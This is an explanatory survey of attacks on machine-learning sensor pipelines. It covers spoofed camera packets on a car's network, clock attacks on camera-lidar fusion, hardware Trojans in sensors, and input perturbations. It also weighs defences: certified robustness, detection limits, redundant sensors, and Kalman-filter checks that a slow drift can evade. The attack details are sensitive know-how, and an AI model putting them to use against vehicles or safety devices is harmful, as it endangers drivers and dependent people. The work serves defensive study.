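Cameras in cars may send their pictures over an Ethernet network that other computers share. An attacker can then attack from one of those computers, without access to the camera or its cable. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) assumes that the attacker has already hacked such a computer and wants to make the driver-assistance system stop the car safely, for example so that the attacker can rob it.

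In Peri and Wool's test car, each picture had 1,216 rows and was sent as 263 data packets, or between four and five rows per packet. Each packet carries numbers that identify the picture and the packet's position in it. Peri and Wool used this structure in three ways.

The simplest attack replaced the full picture. The attack program told the camera to stop, sent a prepared picture of a stop sign and then restarted the camera. The standard does not require the receiver to check that picture numbers increase in order. One manufacturer's software did not check this by default, while another program reported an error when it received old pictures.

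A more selective method replaced a horizontal strip of the frame without stopping the camera. The program sent forged packets with the current frame's number just before the genuine ones, and the receiver put them into the frame. Finally, to hide the edges of the strip, the team copied the same rows from the previous genuine frame, added only the stop sign and sent those rows in the next frame. Because little changes between two frames, the area around the sign looked normal.

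An object detector needed 135 rows, about 11% of the picture, to recognise a false stop sign reliably, but only 65 rows for a false red light. The tests used the detector in place of the car's driving logic, so they did not show a car stopping in response.

Peri and Wool also tested software that looks for sudden changes in colour or movement between frames. It usually detected when the whole picture had been replaced, but on a large collection of varied driving videos it did no better than guessing when only the sign had changed.

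A more successful defence randomly changed the width of each picture by a few pixels. Forged rows of the wrong width no longer line up with the colour filters or with each other, so the false stop sign slants and can turn green. In the road tests, the best attack had a 0.2% chance of keeping a false sign recognisable for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car would take about 2.5 seconds of continuous recognition. The defence assumes that the attacker can't read the commands that set the width in time to match it.

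*Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) notes that newer in-vehicle networks can authenticate messages, which hinders attackers who plug in their own hardware.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

An attacker on a car's network can mislead a model without altering the camera images. Many cars combine these images with data from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Combining readings from several sensors into one estimate is called sensor fusion. The software has to match each image with a lidar scan from the same moment, usually by using the timestamps that the sensors' computers attach.

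Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the time-based matching of camera and lidar data. On a test network of four small computers, three handled the camera data, lidar data and fusion, and the fourth belonged to the attacker. The computers synchronised their clocks with whichever one advertised the best clock, without checking that this was true. The attacker's computer advertised the best clock and then repeatedly set the time back.

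Data recorded at different moments could now carry nearly identical timestamps. The fusion software accepted a pair if its timestamps differed by at most 0.1 seconds, and it had no independent way to check how far apart in time the measurements were taken.

In separate tests on recorded drives, the team delayed lidar data by one frame. One detector's average precision fell from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. The lidar made about ten scans a second, so a car approaching at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres between scans, and a box drawn around its old position no longer fits.

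Delaying the camera barely affected that detector. A tracker that followed objects from frame to frame had the opposite weakness, and a three-frame camera delay cut its accuracy for cars by 73%. The harm depends on which sensor a model relies on more, so adding a second sensor does not by itself protect against the loss of the first. In a driving simulator, replaying old sensor messages with new timestamps caused collisions and needless braking.

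### A weakness built into the sensor

Someone in the supply chain can tamper with the device before the owner first switches it on. Replacing the whole sensor gives the attacker control over every reading, but the substitute must produce believable measurements, respond to the same settings and manage its queue and status signals like the original. A poor copy could fail when the firmware first configures it, even if its readings look normal.

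A hardware Trojan avoids much of this difficulty because the genuine sensor keeps working until the attacker activates the Trojan. It consists of a *trigger*, the condition that activates it, and a *payload*, the harmful effect that follows. Earlier triggers were mostly rare digital inputs or software commands. In *SenTrojan*, Wang and colleagues built Trojans triggered by sound, ultrasound, light or radio waves reaching the sensor, so the attacker needs no access to the device's software.

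Their *logic-based* design adds a small circuit that monitors the sensor's voltage without noticeably disturbing it. The circuit checks whether the signal has a chosen strength or frequency, and it can also require the signal to last longer than a brief factory test. When these conditions are met, the payload switches the output to a preset value and can hold it there after the signal stops, until someone resets the sensor. If the sensor doesn't respond to any signal the attacker can send from a distance, the design includes an extra transducer, such as a light detector inside a thermometer.

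The *effect-based* design has no separate trigger circuit. Its designer worsens one of the imperfections that make ordinary signal injection possible, for instance by making an amplifier clip one side of a vibration before the other. The attacker's signal then serves as both trigger and payload. The design requires at most one added component, and in one thermometer the only change was a longer wire. An inspector might mistake such a change for a manufacturing defect or a way of saving money. But the attacker has to keep sending the signal and can produce only the errors that the chosen imperfection allows.

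Wang and colleagues tested 14 sensors whose transducers work on six different principles. They tried to trigger each Trojan 50 times. The average success rate was above 95%, and individual rates ranged from 82% to 100%. The lowest rate was for a light sensor whose packaging weakened the laser. No Trojan activated accidentally during the tests, which included three days of monitoring for light sensors and ten hours of household sounds for microphones.

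In tests, outside signals affected sensors with altered hardware more than they affected unmodified ones. Sound shifted the reading of an altered inclination sensor by up to 159 degrees but did not distort an unmodified one. An altered microphone turned ultrasound into commands that speech-recognition models transcribed, while the original recorded only noise. Ultrasound from a metre away could make an altered infrared detector in a commercial intrusion alarm miss a person or report someone who wasn't there. In a simulation, a car hit an obstacle when researchers made its brake-pedal sensor read zero.

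Before activation, the altered sensors' drift, noise and response time differed by less than 5% from those of unmodified sensors. Power consumption was a clearer sign of tampering, differing by up to 16.5% for one inclination sensor. Wang and colleagues argue that normal use hides this difference, because a microphone can use more than twice as much power in a noisy room as in a silent one. Testing in a quiet, controlled setting would remove much of that variation.

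These measurements show that a Trojan could pass an ordinary functional test. They are weaker evidence about visual inspection, because the team built the added circuits as prototypes on circuit boards around commercial sensors. The compact version for a microphone occupied about 6 by 2 millimetres. An inspector could also compare a sensor's electrical resistance to changing signals with that of a trusted example. This might reveal the extra circuit of a logic-based Trojan, but a slightly longer wire would be much harder to detect. A buyer whose sensors all came from the same factory might also have no trusted example.

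### Changing the input after an honest capture

Even if the sensor and its wires are sound, malicious software can change the input while it waits in memory. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) studied an early version of this attack in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*. They assumed that the camera delivered a clean picture and that the attacker could alter the program that sends the picture to an AI accelerator, a chip designed for neural-network arithmetic.

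The program combined each picture with one stored universal perturbation, but it never added the two directly. An image-recognition network starts by sliding small grids of numbers, called filters, over the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels by the filter's numbers and sums the results. If h is a filter, x the picture, δ the perturbation and ∗ this operation, then

h ∗ (x + δ) = h ∗ x + h ∗ δ.

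The program placed the rows of the perturbation between the rows of the picture and used each row of the filter twice. The accelerator then produced the same sums as if the program had altered the picture beforehand. This doubled the multiplications in the network's first layer but left the later layers unchanged.

The researchers limited the perturbation to 5% of the images' maximum pixel value. Across 50,000 images, it changed between 84.2% and 90.8% of the labels given by four networks that were already several years old. Random noise of the same size only slightly reduced accuracy, so the changes depended on the perturbation's pattern and not just its size. The rates include labels that were wrong before the attack. The researchers measured these rates in an ordinary software test, where they added the perturbation to the images, and demonstrated the row-by-row method separately in a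 simulation of the accelerator.

An attacker with this much control over the hardware could often change the model's answer directly. But altering the input instead leaves the model's stored parameters intact, so checking those parameters would not reveal the attack. A filter that examines pictures as they leave the camera would also miss the change, because it happens later.

A more recent attack tailors the change to each scene. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes that the attacker has broken into a small computer that processes video near the camera. The attacker's program runs its own object detector to find the target in each frame and alters only that part of the picture. The attacker does not need to know in advance where a pedestrian will appear, but the program has to work fast enough to keep up with the video.

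## Why can a model trained to resist adversarial inputs still be fooled?

Sadi and colleagues limited their perturbation to 5% of the maximum pixel value. Robust training is meant to help a model withstand small, computed changes like this. An attacker who aims a signal at a sensor or replaces a camera's output has no reason to keep the change small, so a model can pass robustness tests that use small changes and still give a wrong answer under attack.

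In adversarial training, developers search for the change within the perturbation budget that most increases the model's error, train the model on the altered input, and repeat. If f is the model and y the correct label, they try to minimise the average value of

max loss(f(x + δ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out that the search finds the worst δ only approximately. There may be a worse δ than any the model trained on, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness. The best result they cite on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, is 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images.

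Certified robustness adds a proof, called a certificate, that no change to an input x within a radius ε can alter the model's answer. *RRISE* (2026) notes that this holds whatever the source of the change. A certificate would therefore cover the effects of a loudspeaker or a radio transmitter if they stayed within that radius.

### When the attacker's inputs fit inside the budget

Let s be the scene, a the attacker's signal and g the sensor pipeline, so that the model receives x = g(s, a). Without an attack it receives g(s, 0). In a given scene, the attacker can produce the inputs

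R(s) = {g(s, a), for every signal a the attacker can send}.

A guarantee with budget ε covers a ball around the honest input:

B = {x, where ‖x − g(s, 0)‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

The guarantee rules out every attack on this scene only if all of R(s) lies inside B. If part of R(s) lies outside B, the attacker can choose a signal that produces an input there. The model may still answer correctly, but the guarantee does not cover that input.

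Engineers can sometimes prove that R(s) fits by limiting how much the pipeline amplifies a signal. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. When one function feeds into another, their constants multiply. Brau and colleagues apply this rule to the layers of a neural network, but it holds for any chain of functions, including hardware. If the whole pipeline has constant L for the attacker's signal, and the signal's strength is at most r, then

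‖g(s, a) − g(s, 0)‖ ≤ L·r,

and any budget of at least L·r contains everything the attacker can do.

In the fall detector, a filter lets through about 2% of a false vibration of 2.5 g at 2,502 Hz. Each of the 300 magnitudes then changes by at most 0.05 g, so the total change under p = 2 is at most 0.05 × √300, or about 0.87. This is within both budgets used earlier for this device, 1.75 under p = 2 and 0.1 g under p = ∞.

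The calculation fails if the amplifier in front of the filter clips at 2 g. As shown earlier, the same vibration then lowers the steady reading from 1 g to about 0.64 g. A change of 0.36 g in all 300 samples has a size of about 6.2, well above both budgets.

Both L and r are hard to establish for a real device. An attacker can buy a stronger source, so the only firm limit on the reading is often the point at which the sensor saturates. The engineer also has to know every route into the circuit, because a limit calculated for sound does not apply to light. Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven types, which gives a 7 × 7 table of possible energy conversions inside a sensor.

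In a camera, a small change at the sensor may also not stay small in the picture the model receives. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that a camera's image processing can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or create one. They altered raw images so that the same classifier failed after one camera's processing but not after another's. The attack succeeded against the chosen camera's pipeline 92% of the time. A robustness test on finished pictures therefore doesn't show how large a disturbance the same system can tolerate at the sensor.

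### Eleven rows of a picture

Suppose an attacker replaces 11 rows of a colour picture that has 224 rows of 224 pixels. This is about 5% of the picture, less than half of what Peri and Wool needed for a convincing stop sign. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, so the attacker controls 11 × 224 × 3 = 7,392 values. If each changes by 0.3, the size of the change under p = 2 is

0.3 × √7,392 ≈ 25.8.

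If the changes vary but still average 0.3, the size is at least this large, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

A common budget for image models is 8/255 per value, or about 0.031. A change of 0.3 is almost ten times that. Changing every value in the picture by the full 8/255 would give a size of only 12.2 under p = 2.

Certified radii are even smaller. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* some of the best certified results for ImageNet, a large photograph collection that researchers usually process at about this size. They trained one model for each of two radii.

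| Change or guarantee | Size under p = 2 | Pictures classified correctly with a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate at radius 36/255 | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| Certificate at radius 1 | 1 | 22.4% |
| One row changed by 0.3 per value | 7.8 | – |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 12.2 | – |
| Eleven rows changed by 0.3 per value | 25.8 | – |
| A black picture replaced by a white one | 388 | – |

The model trained for the larger radius, 1, was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, classifying 41.0% of them correctly compared with 57.0% for the other model. Radius 1 allows an attacker who changes a single row to alter each value by only about 10 of its 255 brightness levels.

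Hu and colleagues use networks built to be 1-Lipschitz. Such a network gives each class a score, and a change of size r in the input can reduce the top score's lead over the next by at most √2·r. The certified radius is therefore the lead divided by √2, and a radius of 25.8 would require a lead of about 36.5. In an ordinary network, a large lead does not guarantee a large radius. Brau and colleagues show one in which an input change of about 0.07 was enough to erase a lead of 10.2. They also report that no transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images. This matters here because a transformer-based detector withstood the coloured strips best.

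Randomised smoothing, the other main method, runs into a limit of its own. If a share p_A of the noisy copies gets the same answer, the certified radius is

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. *RRISE* puts the cost at up to 100,000 copies per picture. Even if all 100,000 agree, the usual error rate of 0.1% allows the conclusion only that p_A is at least about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. To reach 25.8, σ would have to be about 6.8. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, noise that strong would bury the picture.

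The gap remains under p = 1, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists an earlier method that certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. These pictures have only 32 rows of 32 pixels, but changing every value in a single row by 0.3 gives a size of 28.8.

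For Wi-Fi sensing, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes report average certified radii between 0.49 and 0.59. They standardised their data so that a typical value is about 1, which gives a laboratory sample of 85,500 values a length of about 292. If the radii are in the same units, the attack they used to test the defences had a length of about 92, more than 150 times the radius. On three of the four datasets, the average radius was 0.59 with almost no variation between models. This suggests that the noise level and the number of noisy copies limited the radius, rather than the models.

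Better training could enlarge these radii, but only up to a point. Two pictures of the same street might differ only in a traffic light of 20 × 20 pixels, pure red in one and pure green in the other. Two color values per pixel change by 1, so the pictures are √800, or about 28.3, apart. If a model had a certified radius of 14.2 around both, the two balls would overlap, and the model would have to output both "red" and "green" for any picture in the overlap. A model that distinguishes the two lights therefore cannot have a radius of 25.8 around both pictures.

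### A false input that the model classifies correctly

Feed substitution takes this overlap to its extreme. The older man falls while an interposer replays a minute of him sitting in his chair. For the model,

g(fall, a) = g(sitting, 0).

The two inputs are identical, so any model gives them the same label. If that label is "no fall", the model misses this fall, and if it is "fall", the model raises a false alarm whenever he sits in this way. Adding replayed recordings to the training data with the label "fall" would only train the model to raise those false alarms.

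By the usual standard, the model has made no error. It received readings from a man who was sitting down and classified them correctly. The mistake is assuming that the readings describe the present. Similarly, when Man and colleagues projected a stop sign into a camera, an object detector labelled it a stop sign, which is what the picture showed.

A certificate can even be valid for a false input. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A certificate for the replayed readings would prove that small further changes could not turn "no fall" into "fall", which helps an attacker who wants to hide the fall.

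### What the input alone can reveal

A developer might accept that the classifier can't solve this problem and add a second program to flag suspicious inputs. How well any such program can work depends on how much false data differ from genuine data.

Let P be the probability distribution of honest inputs and Q that of injected ones, with densities p and q. A detector flags every input in some set D. Its true-positive rate is Q(D), the share of injected inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is P(D), the share of honest inputs it flags. The difference is

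Q(D) − P(D) = ∫ over D of (q − p).

To make this integral as large as possible, D should contain every input where q is greater than p and leave out every input where it is smaller. For any detector, therefore,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ ∫ over {q > p} of (q − p) = TV(P, Q).

The quantity on the right is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The same limit applies to a detector that makes some decisions at random, because its rates are averages of the rates of deterministic detectors.

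The fall detector examines a new window every second, or 86,400 a day. A tamper detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 86 untampered windows a day, which is a lot for one household. If the total variation distance between the distributions of untampered and injected windows were 0.05, a detector with this rate could catch at most 5.1% of injected windows. If the attacker replays untampered windows chosen to follow the same distribution as new ones, the distance is 0, and the detector does no better than flagging windows at random.

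Longer recordings can help, because a small difference between single windows may add up over an hour. Preprocessing can erase differences between inputs, for example by reducing them to a few symbols, but it can't create differences between identical inputs. A detector that reads the raw samples therefore has at least as much information as one that reads only the model's input.

The limit describes the best possible detector, which would need to know Q. In reality the attacker chooses Q, and the developer has to guess it. The model's own confidence is an unreliable warning sign. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that many common networks can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from anything in their training data.

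Checking several models' answers against each other works better, within limits. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) combines several models with rules such as "a cat is an animal". If an attacker makes one model report a cat while another reports that the picture contains no animal, the rule lowers the probability of "cat". On pictures of primates, the combined system's certified robustness was above 50% even when an attacker could target half of the models with changes of up to 0.5, measured in the L2 norm.

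However, all of these models receive the same picture. If an attacker substitutes a recording of a real cat, one model outputs "cat", the other outputs "animal", and the two outputs satisfy the rule. Detecting such a substitution requires information from outside x, such as a second sensor's reading or a measurement of the interference itself.

### Crude noise and computed triggers

Not every injected signal fools a model. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the ball, but the model often still classifies them correctly, as the Co-DETR detector mostly did with the coloured strips. Brau and colleagues note that random changes are rarely adversarial unless they are large.

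The difference between crude and computed changes also appears in motion data. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) tested both kinds of change on three sets of accelerometer and gyroscope readings. One model classified whether two walking samples came from the same person, and the other two classified activities such as sitting and climbing stairs.

| Change to the readings | Success, walking identity | Success, MotionSense activities | Success, UCI activities |
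|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 1 unit per value | 7% | 20% | 67% |
| Fixed, 1 unit per value | 39% | 72% | 67% |
| Fixed, 5 units per value | 84% | 81% | 72% |
| Short stretches set to zero | 14% | 3% | 2% |
| Computed trigger | 91% | 98% | 97% |

The computed triggers changed each value by only 0.08 to 0.22 units on average, less than half as much as the random noise. A crude, fixed change of five units still fooled all three models most of the time. Chathoth and Lee consider such a change easy to spot in a plot of the data, but nobody plots a fall detector's readings before the alarm goes off.

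The paper calls its attack a backdoor, a term that usually means that someone has tampered with a model's training so that a hidden trigger controls its output. Here the attacker leaves the training alone. A second network, the trigger generator, reads each window of data and computes a small change for it. During its own training, the generator learns to minimise

loss(target label, model's answer) + λ‖δ‖²,

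where the first term rewards a successful attack, the second keeps the change small, and λ sets the balance between them. The triggers are therefore adversarial examples tailored to each input.

This makes the study a fair test of adversarial training. On the walking data, the researchers retrained the classifier on inputs containing one generator's triggers, and it then classified 94.12% of such inputs correctly. But when they trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, the new triggers fooled it 87% of the time, compared with 91% before retraining.

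The attacker in this study has much more access than one with a loudspeaker. They can read and rewrite every sample before the device uploads it, and can query the cloud service that runs the model. The training procedure also uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the model's answer. A service that returns only a label does not provide them, so an attacker would need a copy of the model or a way to estimate the gradients.

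Software and sound attacks also differ in timing. A window in the UCI data lasts 2.56 seconds, and the generator needs the whole window to compute the trigger. Malicious software can hold the data back that long, but an attacker with a loudspeaker would know what to play only after the sensor had taken the readings. The 87% figure therefore doesn't apply to sound attacks. The study also doesn't show that a retrained model would resist them, because the retraining covered computed triggers, not the offsets and slow waves that sound produces.

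Developers can train for those directly. Instead of searching the ball around x, they can search the inputs that an attacker can reach, and minimise

max loss(f(g(s, a)), y), over all signals a the attacker can send.

Lu and colleagues trained robot-control models on simulated sensor attacks, with good results. The benefit depends on how closely the simulation matches the real pipeline and whether the attack leaves enough of the scene in the data to determine a correct answer. A model can learn to recognise a pedestrian behind coloured strips, but no training can help it find one when the attack replaces the live feed with a recording of an empty street. If the attack removes one kind of information, training can also make the model ignore that information altogether. Watanabe and colleagues found this in robots that could no longer distinguish colours.

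### Do attacks on stored inputs set an upper bound?

Most robustness studies alter the stored input because this is easy to do and repeat. Many researchers think the results overstate how vulnerable models are, since a real signal cannot set each value separately. Some evidence supports this view. The images that Man and colleagues projected into cameras worked much less often at longer distances, where the resulting ghost images could hold less detail. Willers and colleagues add that altering the raw data recorded in a vehicle requires hacking into the vehicle, so attacks that change objects on the street are much easier to carry out on a large scale.

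Gopalakrishnan and Hailes argue that working out the worst possible over-the-air attack is mathematically intractable, because a Wi-Fi receiver contains steps, such as automatic gain control, that have no usable gradient. They therefore change the stored channel state, and write that this "establishes a strict mathematical upper bound for adversarial disruption".

Let T be the set of inputs that a test covers. The worst result in T is an upper bound on what an attacker can do only if T contains all of R(s). The test must also find the worst input in T or prove a limit on how bad its result can be. A search that misses the worst input gives a figure that is too low, as theirs did for identity in everyday settings.

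The largest change they allowed was 56% of the input's size. They point out that multiplying a signal x by α is the same as adding (α − 1)x, so their additive changes include multiplicative ones. The algebra is correct, but the added part is |α − 1| times the size of x, so it stays within the limit only if α is between 0.44 and 1.56. Replacing a sample with an unrelated one of equal size takes an even larger change, about √2 times the sample's size, or 141%.

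Attackers can also sometimes work around the lack of a gradient. The image processors that Phan and colleagues attacked were sealed hardware with no gradient either, so they trained a neural network to imitate each processor, computed the attack on the imitation and used it on the real device. They argue that earlier physical attacks ignored the camera's processing and therefore did worse than digital ones. Their own attack through the lens of a chosen camera succeeded about 90% of the time. A gap between digital and physical results may therefore partly reflect how much effort has gone into the physical attack. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes suggest a similar approach for Wi-Fi, and they list validation against real wireless attacks as a next step.

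An attacker could be malicious software on the device that runs the model. The software could replace the stored sample with a recording of another activity instead of searching for a subtle change. This attack succeeds whenever the model classifies the recording correctly, so it works more often against a more accurate model. On laboratory activities, white-box attacks fooled the simplest network, the MLP, only 4.2% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five networks. Its F1 score on genuine recordings was 97%, so a substituted recording would fool it about that often.

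## Do additional sensors and plausibility checks catch false data?

Since a good replay looks like live data to any program that sees only the model's input, the obvious remedy is another sensor.

Suppose the older man's fall detector also contains a gyroscope. A person who falls usually goes from upright to lying, so the gyroscope should register a turn of roughly 90 degrees at about the time of the impact. An attacker who fakes the impact with sound would also have to fake the turn at the right moment, usually with a second tone, because the two sensors resonate at different frequencies. Faking both readings is even harder when the sensors work on different physical principles. The defence that Tharayil, Farshteindiker and colleagues (2019) describe in *Sensor Defense In-Software (SDI)* works because magnets don't disturb a gyroscope and sound doesn't disturb a magnetometer.

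Engineers can use an additional sensor for sensor fusion or for a plausibility check. Fusion combines the readings, mainly to improve accuracy, and may pass on part of the error from a false one. A plausibility check compares the readings and raises an alarm if they disagree, but with only two sensors it can't show which one is wrong. With three sensors that measure the same quantity, software can use the middle reading. If an attacker has falsified only one reading, the middle one always lies within the range of the two unaltered readings.

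### How far a false reading moves the estimate

The usual way to combine independent sensors is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, a measure of how much its errors scatter:

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²).

When two position sensors have error variances of 1 and 9 square metres, their readings get weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.9 square metres, the lowest of any weighting if the errors come from ordinary noise and not tampering.

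An attacker who shifts the first sensor's reading by 10 metres moves the estimate by 9 metres, while the same shift in the second sensor's reading moves it by only 1 metre. With equal weights, the estimate would move by 5 metres in either case, but the variance without an attack would rise from 0.9 to 2.5. The weighting that gives the best accuracy without an attack therefore also makes the more accurate sensor a more effective target.

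Most navigation systems use a Kalman filter, which recalculates the weights continually. The filter predicts the device's position from its last estimate and its motion sensors, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement z:

new estimate = prediction + K·(z − prediction), where K = P/(P + R).

Here P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement. If P is 1 and R is 9, a measurement gets a weight of 0.1. If the prediction becomes less certain and P rises to 81, the weight is 0.9, and the same false measurement shifts the estimate nine times as far.

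### When one sensor dominates

Nashimoto and colleagues studied systems that calculate a device's orientation from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, falsifying one sensor could change the fused orientation if that sensor dominated the calculation, but this did not work with every sensor. Han and Kim, in *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, note that when noise is low, the fusion filter gives the accelerometer and magnetometer so much weight that they suppress an attack on the gyroscope alone.

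*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether one sensor can dominate the others in a self-driving car. It examined the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo system, which combines satellite positions with data from motion sensors and a lidar program that matches laser scans to a detailed map. The software also rejects any measurement that differs too much from its prediction.

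The team searched for the worst attack by testing false satellite positions up to 10 metres to either side, over 10-second stretches of a recorded drive. In 71% of cases, fusion kept the position error from even the worst attack below 50 centimetres, less than the roughly 90 centimetres needed to leave a local road. The rejection test limited the first false shift to a few centimetres, and five lidar corrections then arrived before the next satellite position.

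In 14% of the stretches, however, the estimate moved more than 2 metres, and the error grew exponentially. The prediction or the lidar position was unusually uncertain at these times, so the software gave the satellite position more weight. Once the satellite position had pulled the estimate far enough away, the genuine lidar positions differed so much from the prediction that the outlier check, which was meant to exclude false data, rejected them.

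An attacker can't observe the filter's uncertainty directly, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, holds a small false shift until the victim's car starts to drift, then increases the shift rapidly. In *The Ghost Navigator* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that the car's motion also matters, though the earlier analysis had considered it unimportant. Acceleration makes the filter give more weight to the satellite position, and an attacker can cause that acceleration by braking in front of the victim's car and then letting it speed up again.

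| Attack and conditions | Car leaves the road | Car enters the opposite lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, best settings for each of six recorded drives | At least 97% | At least 91.3% |
| FusionRipper, settings chosen beforehand | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| FusionRipper in the test by Zhang and colleagues, with larger spoofing errors | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Motion-based attack in the same test | 82.0% | 73.5% |

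The first row assumes an attacker who happens to use the best settings and has two minutes, so the lower rows better show what an attacker could expect. For all four rows, the researchers fed false positions into software. Zhang and colleagues also tested a small real vehicle at 1 to 4 metres a second, and the false positions made it hit obstacles beside its path.

Neural networks that combine sensors can have a dominant sensor too, but they have no explicit variances for an engineer to inspect. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared object detectors that used a camera, lidar or both. On unaltered data, a detector that combined the inputs in its first layer had a mean average precision of 36.1%, compared with 32.2% for the camera alone and 23.8% for lidar alone. It also usually withstood attacks on one sensor better than the detector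 that used only that sensor.

Adversarial training reduced this advantage. Training on altered camera images often made the combined detectors less robust to attacks on the camera, and it also weakened them against attacks on the lidar. The first-layer detector's precision on unaltered data fell to 20.0%. Training on attacks against both sensors avoided many of these problems but increased robustness only slightly.

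Disturbing only one sensor can seriously harm a model that combines two, even though fusion should help most in that case. Shahriar and colleagues showed this in 2025 with lidar delays, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed it in 2026 with heat lamps. A developer can look for a dominant input by falsifying each sensor's data in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

### One cause, several false readings

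The argument for redundancy assumes that sensors fail separately. Suppose an attack on either of two sensors succeeds one time in ten. If the outcomes are independent, both attacks succeed one time in a hundred. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single disturbance falsifies both sensors. The probability that both are false becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

almost six times as high. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would barely reduce it, because the 5% would remain.

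Redundant sensors can share a weakness, such as a common power line. Interference on the cable can travel through the supply to every sensor connected to it, so Xiao and colleagues consider redundant sensors ineffective against this type of attack. Two accelerometers of the same model also have similar resonant frequencies, so one tone may disturb both. Different models are usually disturbed by different tones, so they provide better redundancy than two of the same model.

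Sensors can also share a bus, a clock or the fusion software. *ConfuSense* describes how false settings sent over the bus, similar to the sleep commands described earlier, could halt a drone's Kalman filter. The drone's control calculations then stopped too, and the drone crashed or strayed more than 30 metres. Additional sensors feeding the same filter would not have helped.

### Comparing sensors through physics

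Two sensors need not measure the same quantity for software to compare them. When a phone turns, the Earth's magnetic field appears to turn the other way. If ω is the rotation that the gyroscope measures and B the field that the magnetometer measures, then in a steady field

dB/dt = −ω × B.

Tharayil and colleagues calculate both sides of the equation and raise an alarm if they differ too much for most of a short period. Suppose sound makes the gyroscope of a motionless phone report a rotation of one radian per second, about an axis at right angles to a magnetic field of 50 microteslas. The right side then has a magnitude of 50 microteslas per second, while the left side is close to zero.

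However, a false rotation exactly around the direction of the field would pass the check, because rotation around that axis leaves B unchanged and the cross product is zero.

In live tests with sound and magnets, the check was between 97% and 99% accurate on two Android phones and 95.7% accurate on a small connected device. On recorded iPhone data, it was only 74.4% accurate. These figures combine missed attacks and false alarms, so they don't give the false alarm rate, which matters in daily use. If just 1% of untampered one-second windows set off an alarm, a phone would raise 864 alarms a day.

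The same team also trained a classifier to find anomalies in one sensor's readings. It was about as accurate, but it would miss a replay of genuine readings. Comparing sensors can catch such a replay, because a recording from one sensor rarely agrees with live data from the other. But if an interposer replays readings that both sensors recorded in the same minute, they agree as well as they did originally.

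Software can make a similar comparison within the sensor-fusion calculation. Help Net Security's *Mitsubishi Electric develops security technology to detect attacks on equipment sensors* describes a program that calculates gravity or the Earth's magnetism in two ways from intermediate values and compares the results. It responds to inconsistencies of more than 42%, so smaller errors would presumably go undetected.

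### Checks against a model of motion

A Kalman filter already contains a plausibility check, since it predicts each measurement before it arrives. The difference r between measurement and prediction is called the innovation. Many systems calculate a test ratio,

T = r²/(S·G²),

and treat the measurement as suspect if T is greater than 1. S is the variance that the filter expects r to have, equal to P + R in the simple case above, and G sets how many standard deviations the check tolerates. If S is 1 square metre and G is 3, the check accepts any position within 3 metres of the prediction.

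A sudden jump of 12 kilometres obviously fails this test. A slow drift may not, because every false position that the filter accepts also shifts its next prediction. Consider a stationary device whose filter tracks only position and gives each measurement a weight K of 0.2. The attacker moves the false position a further distance d at every update. The filter removes a fifth of the difference and the attacker adds d again, so

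next r = (1 − K)·r + d.

The innovation settles at r = d/K. With steps of half a metre, it never exceeds 2.5 metres and the check never fails. After 100 updates, the false position is 50 metres away and the estimate has moved 48 metres. With steps of one metre, the innovation would grow toward 5 metres and fail the check at the fifth update. The check therefore limits how fast an attacker can move the estimate, but it doesn't limit the total distance.

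Adding up the innovations over time detects a slow drift better. In the half-metre example, the sum after 100 updates is 240 metres, while ordinary independent errors would partly cancel out and typically add up to around 10 metres. A real system needs a higher limit than these figures suggest, because ordinary errors are not always independent. For example, a satellite signal that reflects off a building can shift a position the same way many times in a row.

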